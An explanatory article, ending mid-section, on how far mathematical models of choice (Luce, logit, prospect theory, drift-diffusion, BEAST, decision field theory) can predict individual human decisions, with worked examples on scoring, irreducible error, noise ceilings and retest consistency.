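# Can mathematical models predict individual human choices?

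## What does it mean to predict a choice?

Mathematical psychology is the branch of psychology in which researchers write theories as equations or computer programs and compare them with what people do. The Society for Mathematical Psychology includes any theoretical work that uses mathematical methods, formal logic or computer simulation. The field covers perception, memory, learning, language and choice. It began in the nineteenth century with laws that relate the strength of a stimulus to the strength of a sensation, and it grew quickly in the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce and others published formal theories of choice. The early laws were deterministic, predicting one response for each stimulus, but many later theories predict the probability of each response. Researchers test these theories on laboratory and web experiments and, according to Indiana University's *Mathematical Psychology*,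 on real-world data sets that are often very large.

How far mathematical models can predict one person's choices is an open question. When the website Edge asked its contributors "What is the last question?", Emanuel Derman, a physicist who became a financial modeller, answered, "Are accurate mathematical theories of individual human behavior possible?" According to the CFA Institute's account of one of his books, Derman distinguishes theories from models. A theory tries to state what something is and needs confirmation, while a model is an analogy with something familiar, which it always resembles only in part. By that standard, most formulas for human choice are models. Whether they are accurate depends on what they are supposed to predict.

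It is also possible to predict a choice without knowing why the person makes it or whether it does them any good. For example, a shopkeeper who has sold the same customer a lottery ticket every Friday for ten years can predict next Friday's sale without knowing either.

### Rates, probabilities and single choices

Suppose researchers offer people a gamble on a coin toss that wins $25 on heads and loses $10 on tails. They might try to predict three things. The first is the *choice rate*, the share of a group that accepts the gamble. The second is a *choice probability*, the chance that one particular person accepts it on one occasion. The third is the single choice, whether that person accepts or declines on that occasion.

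For gambles, the choice rate in a large group is the average of the members' choice probabilities. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) similarly defines a group's risk of violent reoffending as the arithmetic mean of its members' individual risks, and notes that those individual risks need not be observable. Many different sets of probabilities have the same average. Researchers can observe a choice rate or a single choice, but they can only infer a choice probability.

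It is unclear what the probability of one person's choice means. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics exam. An observer could estimate Karl's chance of failing from his results in other subjects or from other students' results in statistics, but the two estimates will typically differ because they use different information. Having Karl resit the exam many times would not solve the problem if each failure lowered his confidence, because the resits would then change the chance they were meant to measure. The same problems arise in estimating the probability that a gambler will make a particular choice, whether from her other gambles, other people's answers to the same gamble, or her own repeated answers. Dawid concludes that an individual probability has no absolute value, only a value relative to a stated body of information. People can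 still make practical use of it on those terms.

### Scoring a prediction

The most familiar score is *accuracy*, the share of single choices that a model predicts correctly. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how confident the model was. A model that assigns acceptance a 51% probability and one that assigns it 99% both predict "accept", so they get the same accuracy.

*Squared error* uses the probability itself. Write 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, and let q be the forecast probability of acceptance. The squared error of one forecast is (outcome − q)², also known as the Brier score. It is 0 for a confident forecast that turns out right and 1 for a confident forecast that turns out wrong. If the true probability is p, the expected squared error works out as

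p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term depends only on the chooser. The second is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and it is zero when q equals p. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, contrasts it with the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which is not proper. If the true probability is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected distance of 0.42, while an exaggerated forecast of 1 has an expected distance of only 0.30, so training or judging a model on plain distance rewards overconfidence.

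A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. This is a minimum requirement, and a weak one. Dawid compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. The first ignores all evidence and announces 50% every evening. The second always knows the next day's weather and announces 0% or 100%. Both are calibrated, but checking subsets of days can distinguish them. If wet and dry days alternate, it rains on either all or none of the odd-numbered days, so the first forecaster's 50% is badly wrong for those days. Squared error also distinguishes the two, since it is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second.

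All these scores mean little on the data used to build the model, since a model with enough adjustable parts can memorise those data. The proper test is *out-of-sample prediction*, on data that played no part in the fitting. A common procedure is to split the data at random into ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until every part has served as the test. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) uses this procedure for economic experiments. A model of choice can do well on one kind of new data and badly on another, so it also matters whether the test data contain new people, new gambles, or new answers from people whose earlier answers were used in the fitting.

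### One gamble, two populations

If 70% of a large population would accept the coin toss, a model that contains only this number predicts the population's choice rate without error. In a new random sample of 1,000 people, the rate will usually be within one or two percentage points of 70%.

The model is much worse at predicting single choices. Its best guess is "accept" for everybody, which is right 70% of the time. Guessing "accept" for a random 70% of people and "refuse" for the rest would match the overall acceptance rate, but would be right only 58% of the time. If the model instead forecasts a 0.7 probability that each person will accept, its squared error is 0.09 for each of the 70% who accept and 0.49 for each of the 30% who refuse, for an average of 0.21.

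So 70% can be a perfect prediction of the group's acceptance rate but a mediocre prediction of one person's choice. Whether a better model could predict individual choices better depends on how the 70% arises, which we can't tell from the figure alone. It could come from a population in which 70% of people always accept this gamble and 30% never do, or from one in which everyone is alike and accepts with probability 0.7 on each occasion.

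| Population | What the predictor knows | Best accuracy on single choices | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always accept, 30% never do | Only the choice rate | 70% | 0.21 |
| 70% always accept, 30% never do | Each person's choice probability | 100% | 0 |
| Everybody accepts with probability 0.7 | Only the choice rate | 70% | 0.21 |
| Everybody accepts with probability 0.7 | Each person's choice probability | 70% | 0.21 |

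In the first population, any fact that helps sort people into accepters and refusers improves the forecast, and sorting everyone correctly makes it perfect. People in the second population don't divide into accepters and refusers, so even after giving everyone a week of personality tests, the accuracy would stay at 70%.

A simple model of choice can produce either population. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) assumes that each person values an option at some sum of money, and takes cash instead of the option when the cash exceeds that sum plus a random term. If the sums differ between people and the random term is zero, the group splits even though each person chooses consistently. If everyone has the same sum and the random term is large, the group can split in the same proportions, but nobody chooses consistently. Real groups presumably lie between the two.

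Medicine has the same problem. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, asks readers to imagine a trial in which 1,000 patients each try a new treatment once and 700 succeed. The usual reading is that the drug always works for 70% of patients and never for the rest. *The drugs don't work, or do they moderately?* (2004), a University of Glasgow press release on the article, explains that the data fit equally well with a drug that works 70% of the time in every patient. If so, searching for the genes of "non-responders" is futile, because there are none. Searching for the personality trait that makes people refuse the coin toss could be futile for the same reason.

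Researchers cannot work out the types of people, the size of each type and the choice probability within each from one answer per person, however many people answer, because the pooled result is a single number, 0.7. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) studies when researchers can recover such types from pooled shares alone, but its method requires knowing in advance which types could choose which option. That knowledge would help little here. If researchers knew that one type never accepts and another may accept, the second type could still be 70% of the population and always accept, or 90% of it and accept about 78% of the time. The direct remedy is to ask each person the same question repeatedly, but experiments often do this too few times. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) designs its statistical test for data that may have too few repetitions to estimate any one person's choice probability.

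### Irreducible error and the noise ceiling

The 0.21 that remains in the second population is an example of *irreducible error*, the error left to the best possible predictor that uses a stated set of information. Fudenberg and colleagues define it by way of an ideal rule. For every combination of features that the predictor can see, the rule gives the prediction with the lowest expected error, and the irreducible error is what this rule still gets wrong on new cases. (They use it in turn to define a theory's completeness, the share of the achievable reduction in error that the theory attains.)

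Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, describe the same quantity in terms of people. People who look identical to the predictor all get the same forecast, so if they behave differently, some of the forecasts must be wrong. For squared error, the irreducible part is the average spread of outcomes within these groups. *Learning error* is the error the model adds by getting a group's average wrong. A model that forecasts 0.6 for our gamble has a squared error of 0.22, of which 0.21 is irreducible and 0.01 is learning error. More training data or a better algorithm can remove the 0.01, but the 0.21 changes only if the predictor is given different facts or asked to predict something else.

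Extra information can improve a predictor's probabilities without changing its accuracy. Suppose that half the people in the first population have gambled in a casino, and that 85% of them accept the coin toss, compared with 55% of the others. The overall rate is still 70%. A predictor given each person's casino history can forecast 0.85 for the casino-goers and 0.55 for the others, which lowers its expected squared error from 0.21 to about 0.19. Its accuracy stays at 70%, because "accept" is still the better guess for both halves. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that casino visits are unrelated to the choice.

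Choices in the second population may also be more predictable than they look. Suppose everyone in it accepts after a good night's sleep, refuses after a bad one, and sleeps well on seven nights out of ten. Facts about each person still don't help, because everyone is the same, but a predictor that knows how each of them slept last night is right every time. The irreducible error is 0.21 for a predictor with facts about persons and 0 for one with facts about nights. Dawid makes the similar point that a coin toss might become predictable, quantum effects aside, with enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air.

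The *noise ceiling* describes this limit in terms of score instead of error. It is the highest score any predictor could reach on the given data, and it is below a perfect score because the same information can go with different choices. In the second population, a model given only each person's identity has a ceiling of 70% accuracy.

*Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* (Snoek, Jack and colleagues, 2023) tested seven theories of which facial movements express which emotion. Western and East Asian participants each judged 2,400 short animations of faces, built from random combinations of muscle movements, and picked the emotion they saw, if any. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the theories averaged 0.68. The noise ceiling, which is the highest score possible for a model that uses only facial movements,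 averaged 0.88 because people gave different labels to the same movements. A better theory of facial movements could therefore in principle gain another 0.20, but not the last 0.12. The researchers add that facts about the viewer, such as age or sex, might explain part of that remainder, which counts as noise only when a model has no information about the viewer.

A raw score is therefore hard to judge without knowing the highest score possible. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that 55% accuracy would be excellent for predicting whether a stock will rise from its past returns, but terrible for predicting the Earth's motion from the masses and positions of the sun and planets.

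The ceiling itself has to be estimated. Fudenberg and colleagues do this with a lookup table. They group all observations with the same features, record the best prediction for each group, and test the table on new data. This needs many observations for every distinct set of features, which is feasible when thousands of people face the same few gambles. It becomes impractical as the description of each person gets more detailed. Dawid gives the example of predicting the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. Every detail added about Sam shrinks the group of people who match him, until only Sam is left. Other methods can put the ceiling too low. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examined four common estimators for brain recordings and found this error in various settings. An estimate that is too low makes a model seem closer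 to the best possible accuracy than it is.

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that "irreducible" should describe only *aleatoric* error, the randomness that no future knowledge could remove. They classify all error from missing facts, poor measurement or a poor model as *epistemic*, and therefore reducible. On their view, nobody can know how much of today's error is aleatoric, because nobody can know what data people will one day be able to collect. That seems right, and it rules out saying without qualification that a person's choices are unpredictable. It affects the narrower definition that Lundberg and Fudenberg use less, because that definition makes no claim about future knowledge and requires only a list of what the predictor was given. The list should also state what is being predicted, since, as Yan and Rahal note, it is easier to forecast how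 somebody will vote at the next election than how the same person will vote three elections from now.

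## How do formal models turn preferences into choice probabilities?

A model of choice usually assigns a value to each option, then converts those values into the probability that a person picks each one. The second step is necessary because people do not always choose the same way when they face the same options in what seem to be the same circumstances, as Davidson and Marschak noted in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958). A model that only ranked the options would predict the same choice every time.

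### Thurstone and Luce

*A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, considered how people compare weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. A person comparing the same two samples on different days sometimes prefers one and sometimes the other. Thurstone concluded that each sample produces an impression that fluctuates around a most common value, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment.

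His general law lets some impressions fluctuate more than others. It also lets them rise and fall together, since somebody in a generous mood may think better of both samples. The simplest version, which he called Case V, gives every impression the same standard deviation, σ. If the impressions are also independent, then

P(A over B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (σ√2) ),

where u(A) and u(B) are the average impressions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With equal averages the probability is 50%. With averages one σ apart it is 76%, and with averages two σ apart it is 92%. Thurstone used the formula in reverse, to measure how far apart two samples are from how often people prefer one of them.

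In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone writes that the law applies ideally to a single observer who judges every pair several hundred times. Few people would judge handwriting that many times, so he extended the law to groups in which each member judges each pair once. He thought this safe "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices". The population of people who either always or never accept the coin toss is split in this way, and the formula would describe the choice rate of the population but not that of any person in it.

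R. Duncan Luce took a different approach in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. He made no assumption about impressions and instead placed a condition on the probabilities themselves. Suppose a café offers coffee, tea and milk. Luce's *choice axiom* requires the probability of ordering coffee to equal the probability of ordering either coffee or tea, multiplied by the probability of ordering coffee when only coffee and tea are available. If this holds for every option and every menu, each option has a positive number v, and

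P(A) = v(A) / (sum of v over everything on the menu).

If coffee has a v of 6, tea 3 and milk 1, the customer orders coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and milk 10%. When the milk runs out, coffee rises to 67% and tea to 33%, but the odds of coffee against tea stay at two to one. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The axiom also implies that odds multiply. If a person picks A over B with odds of 2 to 1, and B over C with odds of 3 to 1, she must pick A over C with odds of 6 to 1, or 85.7% of the time. Thurstone's Case V gives 86.5% for the same person. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) reports that Luce published a table of such comparisons, in which the two models' predictions for pairs were virtually identical. An experiment would need an enormous number of repetitions to tell them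 apart.

### Random utility and the logit choice rule

Economists restated Thurstone's idea in terms of utility, their word for how much a person values something. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, studied a chooser who draws a ranking of the options at random and picks the highest-ranked option available. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden turned this kind of theory into a practical statistical method, which he applied to how people travel to work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for the Nobel prize the two men shared, sets out the model. Each person picks the option with the highest utility

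U(i) = v(i) + ε(i).

Here v(i) is the part that everybody with the same recorded characteristics shares, and ε(i) is a term the researcher treats as random. A model of this form is a *random utility model*.

The *logit choice rule* follows from the assumption that the random terms are independent draws from a *Gumbel* distribution (also called the double exponential). Its curve is a lopsided bell with a long right tail, and statisticians mostly use it to study the largest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood in a century. The probability that a draw falls below x is exp(−e^(−θx)), where θ is positive and a larger θ makes the curve narrower.

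The derivation takes four steps:

1. Let Y be the time until an alarm clock rings, where the clock is equally likely to ring at every moment and takes one minute on average. The quantity −ln(Y)/θ then has exactly the Gumbel distribution, so we can give each option its own clock and write its utility as v(i) − ln(Y(i))/θ.
2. Multiplying all the utilities by θ and exponentiating them does not change which is largest. The winner is therefore the option with the largest e^(θv(i)) / Y(i), or equivalently the smallest Y(i) / e^(θv(i)).
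3. That last quantity is also the ringing time of an alarm clock, one that runs e^(θv(i)) times as fast. The choice has become a race in which the first clock to ring wins.
4. The chance that a particular clock rings first is its speed divided by the sum of all the speeds.

So

P(i) = e^(θv(i)) / (sum of e^(θv(j)) over all options j),

and for two options

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(v(A) − v(B)))).

This is Luce's formula, with e^(θv) in place of his v. Yellott gives a proof along these lines and credits the result to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley. He then proves a partial converse, which assumes that the random terms are independent and all have the same distribution. Only the Gumbel distribution yields Luce's formula for choices among three options, though some others also yield it for choices between two. Yellott remarks that if Thurstone had used the Gumbel distribution instead of the normal,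 he would in effect have discovered the choice axiom three decades early.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, describe the Luce rule as extensively used in economics and other fields. AI developers use its two-option version to train models on human comparisons.

The number θ is the chooser's *sensitivity*. When θ is zero, she picks at random, and as it grows, she comes closer to always picking the option with the highest v. The standard deviation of each random term is about 1.28/θ, so higher sensitivity means less noise. Only the product of θ and v enters the formula, so a person with strong preferences and a lot of noise can have the same choice probabilities as a person with weak preferences and little noise. In that case, no number of observed choices can distinguish them.

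### From a gamble to a probability

The logit rule needs values to work on. For gambles, the classical source is *expected utility theory*, which weights the utility of each possible amount by its probability:

EU = p(1)·u(x(1)) + p(2)·u(x(2)) + …

If u rises more and more slowly as the amount grows, the person dislikes risk, because the second 50 is worth less to her than the first.

*Cumulative prospect theory*, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), bends the probabilities too. It rests on two principles. Under *diminishing sensitivity*, a change matters less the further it is from a reference point, which for money is usually "no gain or loss" and for probability is either impossibility or certainty. Under *loss aversion*, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. The usual formulas are

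v(x) = x^α for gains and −λ·(size of the loss)^α for losses,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

A single gain x with probability p is worth w(p)·v(x). When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight on each amount is w(the chance of getting at least that much) minus w(the chance of getting more). The model is called "cumulative" because it applies w to these combined probabilities. Losses have their own weighting function.

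Tversky and Kahneman's value of γ for gains, 0.61, gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.5% and a 99% chance a weight of only 91%, which helps to explain why people buy lottery tickets and pay extra for certainty. With their α of 0.88, the coin toss that wins $25 or loses $10 has a gain worth 17.0 and a loss worth 7.6 times the multiplier λ. If both outcomes get the same weight, someone whose λ is above about 2.2 is more likely to refuse the toss than accept it, even though it gains $7.50 on average.

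Now take a choice between a 50% chance of 100 and a sure 45. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the calculation runs as follows:

- The value of 100 is 100^0.88 = 57.5, and the value of 45 is 45^0.88 = 28.5.
- The weight on a 50% chance is w(0.5) = 0.42.
- The gamble is worth 0.42 × 57.5 = 24.2, which is 4.3 less than the sure amount.
- The chance of taking the gamble is 1 / (1 + e^(0.3 × 4.3)) = 0.22.

So the model predicts that this person takes the gamble about 22% of the time, even though the gamble pays 50 on average and the alternative pays 45. Most of her caution comes from the probability weight. If she gave a 50% chance a weight of 0.5, the gamble would be worth 28.8 and she would take it 52% of the time.

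### Noise and near-ties

With a sensitivity of 0.3, each random term has a standard deviation of about 4.3, about the same as the gap between the two options. The noise is the same size for any pair of options, but its effect on the choice depends on the gap. The next table varies only the sure amount, for the same person and gamble. Its last two columns give the best scores a forecaster could expect if they knew the person's choice probabilities exactly.

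| Sure amount | Gamble's value minus sure value | Chance of taking the gamble | Best accuracy | Irreducible squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.2 | 96% | 96% | 0.04 |
| 30 | +4.3 | 78% | 78% | 0.17 |
| 37.4 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 45 | −4.3 | 22% | 78% | 0.17 |
| 60 | −12.5 | 2% | 98% | 0.02 |

When the sure amount is 60, the random terms would have to favour the gamble by more than 12.5 to change her choice, which rarely happens. When it is 37.4, any difference between the random terms decides her choice. The best possible accuracy in predicting her choices therefore ranges from 50% to 98%, depending on the sure amount, even though her preferences and noise stay the same. Experimenters who want to learn about preferences tend to ask about close calls, because they would learn little from offering people a choice between 60 and a gamble worth 37. Even a perfect model will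 predict those close calls poorly.

### Evidence that builds up

The logit rule doesn't describe what happens while a person makes up her mind. The *drift–diffusion model* does. Psychologists developed it for quick judgements, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right, and later applied it to preferences. The decision maker keeps a running total of the evidence for A over B. The total starts at zero and changes at every moment by a steady push μ, the *drift*, plus a random jolt whose size depends on a noise level s. She chooses A when the total reaches a threshold of +a, and B when it reaches −a. The probability of choosing A is

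P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aμ/s²)).

If the drift is proportional to the difference in value, so that μ = k(v(A) − v(B)), the choice probability again follows the logit rule, with θ = 2ak/s². The sensitivity θ therefore depends on how cautious the person is (a), how strongly value drives her evidence (k), and how noisy the evidence is (s).

The model also predicts how long she takes to decide. Her average decision time is (a/μ)·tanh(aμ/s²), which is longest, at a²/s², when the options tie. In the choice between the gamble and the sure 45, doubling her threshold would cut the chance that she gambles from 22% to 7% but roughly triple her average decision time. If the options were tied, doubling the threshold would quadruple the time and leave the probability at 50%. Decision times therefore provide information that choices alone do not. For example, if her threshold stays the same, a quick decision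 suggests that she saw a clear difference between the options.

### Small mental samples

All the models of gambling so far give each gamble one overall value and add noise to it. BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a model by Ido Erev and colleagues, works differently and has no bent values or probability weights. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, set out its rule for two gambles. A person prefers A to B if

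(EV(A) − EV(B)) + (ST(A) − ST(B)) + e > 0.

EV is the ordinary average payoff. ST is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines, and e is normally distributed noise. The idea behind ST is that people rely on habits that worked in situations that felt similar. For each imagined outcome the person uses one of four "sampling tools":

- *Unbiased* draws an outcome with its stated probability.
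- *Uniform* treats every possible outcome as equally likely, as might be wise for somebody who has learned to distrust stated odds.
- *Contingent pessimism* takes the worst outcome, as if an opponent could influence the result. It applies only under certain conditions on the payoffs.
- *Sign* registers only whether the outcome is a gain or a loss, which suits situations where the main aim is to avoid losing.

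In the same choice between a 50% chance of 100 and a sure 45, the average payoffs favour the gamble by 5. Suppose we leave out e and the person imagines three outcomes, all with the unbiased tool. Each outcome favours the gamble by 55 or the sure amount by 45, and she gambles if at least two are wins, which happens half the time. If one of the three comes from contingent pessimism instead, that sample is a certain loss, so both of the others must be wins and the chance of gambling falls to 25%. That is close to the 22% from prospect theory, though she has not distorted any payoff or probability. Small samples also make people overlook rare events. Three unbiased draws will miss a 1% prize 97% of the time, whereas the uniform tool makes the same prize come up far more often.

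In prospect theory, the value of one gamble does not depend on the other. In BEAST, the person uses the same tool on both options and imagines both having the same luck. Suppose A pays 100 or 0 and B pays 90 or −10, each with even odds. Someone who imagined the two separately would see B ahead a quarter of the time, when she pictured B paying 90 and A paying 0. If a lucky draw from one always comes with a lucky draw from the other, A is ahead every time. Agassi and Plonsky interpret this feature as anticipated regret, because the choice depends on how much better the other option would have turned out.

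Because BEAST has no simple formula for choice probability, researchers simulate many choosers, each with a different noise level, sample size and tendency to use the biased tools, and count how many take the gamble. *How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) relies even less on utility. It sorts people's choices by simple rules that have no parameters to fit, such as "pick the option with the better worst outcome".

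### When a new option changes the odds

Luce's axiom can give implausible predictions when options resemble each other. Gerard Debreu pointed this out in 1960 with an example about recordings of Debussy and Beethoven, which other economists later turned into one about buses. In the standard version, given by Blavatskyy (2023), a commuter is equally likely to travel by car or by blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom requires the odds of car against blue bus to stay even, so each of the three options gets a probability of one third. But the red bus gives her no new reason to leave her car at home, so we would expect the car to keep its half and each bus to get a quarter, which makes the odds of car against blue bus two to one.

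The mistake is to assume that the random terms are independent. Whatever makes the commuter favour the blue bus, perhaps rain or a lack of parking, also makes her favour the red one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes two ways to fix this. The *nested logit* model groups similar options, so the commuter in effect chooses first between car and bus, then between bus colours. The *mixed logit* model combines groups of people with different tastes, and each group follows the ordinary logit rule. If half of all commuters nearly always drive and half nearly always take a bus, about half still drive when the red bus is added, even though the axiom holds within each group. McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that mixed logit models can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes.

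The buses are an extreme case of the *similarity effect*, in which a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. The effect can change which option is most popular. If 55% of people prefer X to Y, and a near-copy of X takes half of X's supporters, Y leads with 45%.

The *attraction effect* is harder to model. Suppose flat X is close to work but expensive, and flat Y is cheap but far away. The letting agent adds flat D, which is as close as X but costs even more. Hardly anybody chooses D, but more people now choose X. Consumer researchers have repeatedly observed this pattern, and no random utility model can produce it if adding D leaves people's utilities for X and Y unchanged. Anybody who ranks X first among the three flats must also rank X above Y, so the share who choose X from three cannot exceed the share who choose it from two. Correlated random terms and mixtures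 of tastes don't help, because this argument holds for every ranking a person might have.

*Decision field theory*, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, is a relative of the drift–diffusion model that can produce both effects. Each option has a preference state that changes from moment to moment, and the person chooses the first option whose state reaches a threshold. The update rule is

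new state of i = s·(old state of i) − (sum of c(i,j)·(old state of j) over the other options j) + V(i).

V(i) is the momentary advantage of option i on whichever feature the person is thinking about. The number s sets how well the person retains earlier impressions. c(i,j) sets how strongly options i and j inhibit each other, and it is larger when they are more alike.

The similarity effect comes from shifting attention. While the person thinks about her commute, X and its near-copy both gain, so they take choices from each other. While she thinks about rent, Y gains alone. The attraction effect comes from inhibition. D compares badly with the alternatives, so its state falls below zero. Inhibition subtracts this negative state from the states of D's neighbours, which raises them, and X rises most because it is nearest. Inhibition also produces a *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes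 more popular when a new one makes it the middle of the range.

Decision field theory also predicts that the attraction effect should grow as people deliberate for longer, because inhibition takes time to build up. If the effect came from a hasty shortcut, it should instead grow under time pressure. Experimenters have found that longer deliberation strengthens the effect and time pressure weakens it, which favours decision field theory. However, the theory has many more adjustable numbers than the logit rule, which has only θ.

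### What the random term stands for

The random term has at least three possible meanings. The first is error, where a person has one fixed preference but sometimes fails to act on it because she misreads an amount or clicks the wrong button. In ordinary choice experiments, nobody knows the subjects' true utilities, so Duffy and Smith (2020), in *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, had subjects choose among lines whose value depended only on their length. The experimenters therefore knew which choice was best and could attribute the others to imperfect perception.

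The random term can also represent preferences that vary, as in a theory Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1995. In their theory, as Braga explains in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, each individual has a set of preference orderings and draws one at random for each decision. Every choice then correctly expresses what the person wanted at that moment.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, McFadden treated individual choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the researcher's incomplete information, whereas the psychologists Thurstone and Luce treated choice as inherently probabilistic. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden describes a population whose tastes differ, with a tipping point at which people switch from one alternative to another. If a road toll goes up, for example, each driver stays or switches for her own reasons, and the researcher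 assigns a probability to the choice because he can't see those reasons.

All three interpretations can produce the same 22% probability of choosing the gamble over a sure 45. The person may always prefer the 45 but choose the gamble by mistake 22% of the time. She may prefer the gamble on 22% of occasions. Or she may belong to a group whose members look the same to the researcher, although 22% of them always gamble and the rest never do. The formula and its fit to the data are identical in each case, so a good fit is not evidence for any one interpretation over the others.

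Asking the same person again can rule out the idea that fixed differences between people explain everything, but it doesn't separate errors from moods or from unrecorded facts about the occasion. Choices in which one option is plainly better are more useful. Offered 45 or 44 for sure, a person who follows the logit rule with the numbers above would take the 44 about 46% of the time, because the two amounts are so close in value. Varying tastes couldn't explain this, since no taste for risk makes 44 better than 45, so anyone who took the 44 would have to be making a mistake. BEAST sets its noise to zero when one option offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount. In most choices that interest researchers, no option is plainly better, and the three interpretations remain hard to tell apart.

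The two interpretations, that such choices are mistakes or that they reflect what the person wanted at the time, still have different consequences. An adviser trying to work out what was good for the person who gambles 22% of the time would ignore the gambles under the first interpretation but not under the second.

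## How often do people repeat their own choices?

The most direct way to measure a person's consistency is to ask her the same question twice. The share of choices she repeats is her *retest agreement*. Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023) note in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* that people in earlier experiments usually changed between 20% and 30% of their choices, and close to half on some tasks. The options were the same both times, so a model that uses only the description of the options must get some of these choices wrong.

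### Experiments with repeated gambles

In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), Mosteller and Nogee offered each bet several times to find out how often a subject accepted it, as *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) explains. Their subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Moscati describes the bets in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. The experimenters showed the subject a hand of poker dice, such as a pair of sixes, and told him the odds of beating it. If he accepted the bet, he rolled five dice, winning a stated prize if he beat the hand and losing 5 cents if he didn't.

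Mosteller and Nogee then looked for the prize at which a subject accepted the bet half the time, and treated him as indifferent at that point. This let them draw a utility curve for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. They used the curves to predict responses to more complicated bets involving two hands. They described the predictions as "not so good as might be hoped", but the general direction was correct.

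Later experimenters tended to ask more questions and repeat each one less often. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked subjects the same 100 questions about pairs of gambles on two occasions, to test whether newer theories described people better than expected utility theory. For many subjects, they could not establish that several of the newer theories were better.

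Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, measured how often people repeat their own choices. They recruited 58 people on a university campus, who each answered 30 questions a week for three weeks. Every question was a choice between a safe amount and a gamble. The researchers repeated half of the first week's questions in the second week and the other half in the third, mixed with new ones.

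The group's choices were fairly stable. The correlation between the choice rates at the first and second asking was 0.85, and the more popular option was the same both times for 82% of the questions. A few rates changed a lot. For example, when the choice was between a sure 8.00 and a gamble that paid 17.10 with a 10% chance and 6.90 otherwise, the share who gambled rose from 38% to 63%.

Individuals were much less consistent. Sifar and Srivastava measured this with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

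κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means a person repeats her choices no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means she repeats them all. The median was 0.32. Someone who gambles on half of the questions would repeat 50% of her choices by chance, so a kappa of 0.32 means she repeats 66%. For someone who gambles on 70% of the questions, the same kappa means she repeats 71% of her choices.

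In a second experiment, 47 people learned what each option paid by pressing buttons to draw sample outcomes. The results looked similar, with a correlation of 0.89 for the group and a median kappa of 0.33 for individuals. But kappa rose above 0.7 for questions where a person's two sets of samples showed almost the same difference in average payoff between the options. Much of the apparent inconsistency in this task therefore came from people seeing different samples.

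Kovalenko and colleagues analysed a larger experiment from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. In it, 142 people chose one gamble from each of 91 pairs, then chose again about two weeks later with the order of the questions and the positions of the gambles reversed. On average, people switched on 29% of the pairs, but the majority choice changed on only four pairs.

### Why groups are steadier than their members

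Group choice rates are more stable than individual choices because individual switches largely cancel out. If as many people switch from the gamble to the safe amount as switch the other way, the share choosing the gamble stays the same.

Switches in opposite directions don't fully cancel out in small groups. About 29 people answered each of Sifar and Srivastava's repeated questions twice. If 29 people each switch independently a third of the time, with no overall trend, the choice rate will typically move by about 11 percentage points, as it does in the data. Among 1,000 similar people, it would move by less than two points. The correlation of 0.85 is therefore not higher mostly because the group was small.

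Sifar and Srivastava propose the retest correlation as a benchmark for models, and suspect that models exceeding it have fit the quirks of one data set. That seems too strict, because sampling noise in both sessions lowers the retest correlation, while a model that predicted the underlying choice rates exactly would have no such noise. If the noise is independent and equally large in both sessions, such a model would have a correlation of √0.85, or about 0.92, with either one. It could therefore beat the retest correlation of 0.85 without overfitting.

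Switching also provides evidence about how a group's choice rate arises. Suppose everybody picks an option with the same probability p. A person can pick it first and reject it later, or the reverse, so the expected share of people who switch is

2p(1 − p).

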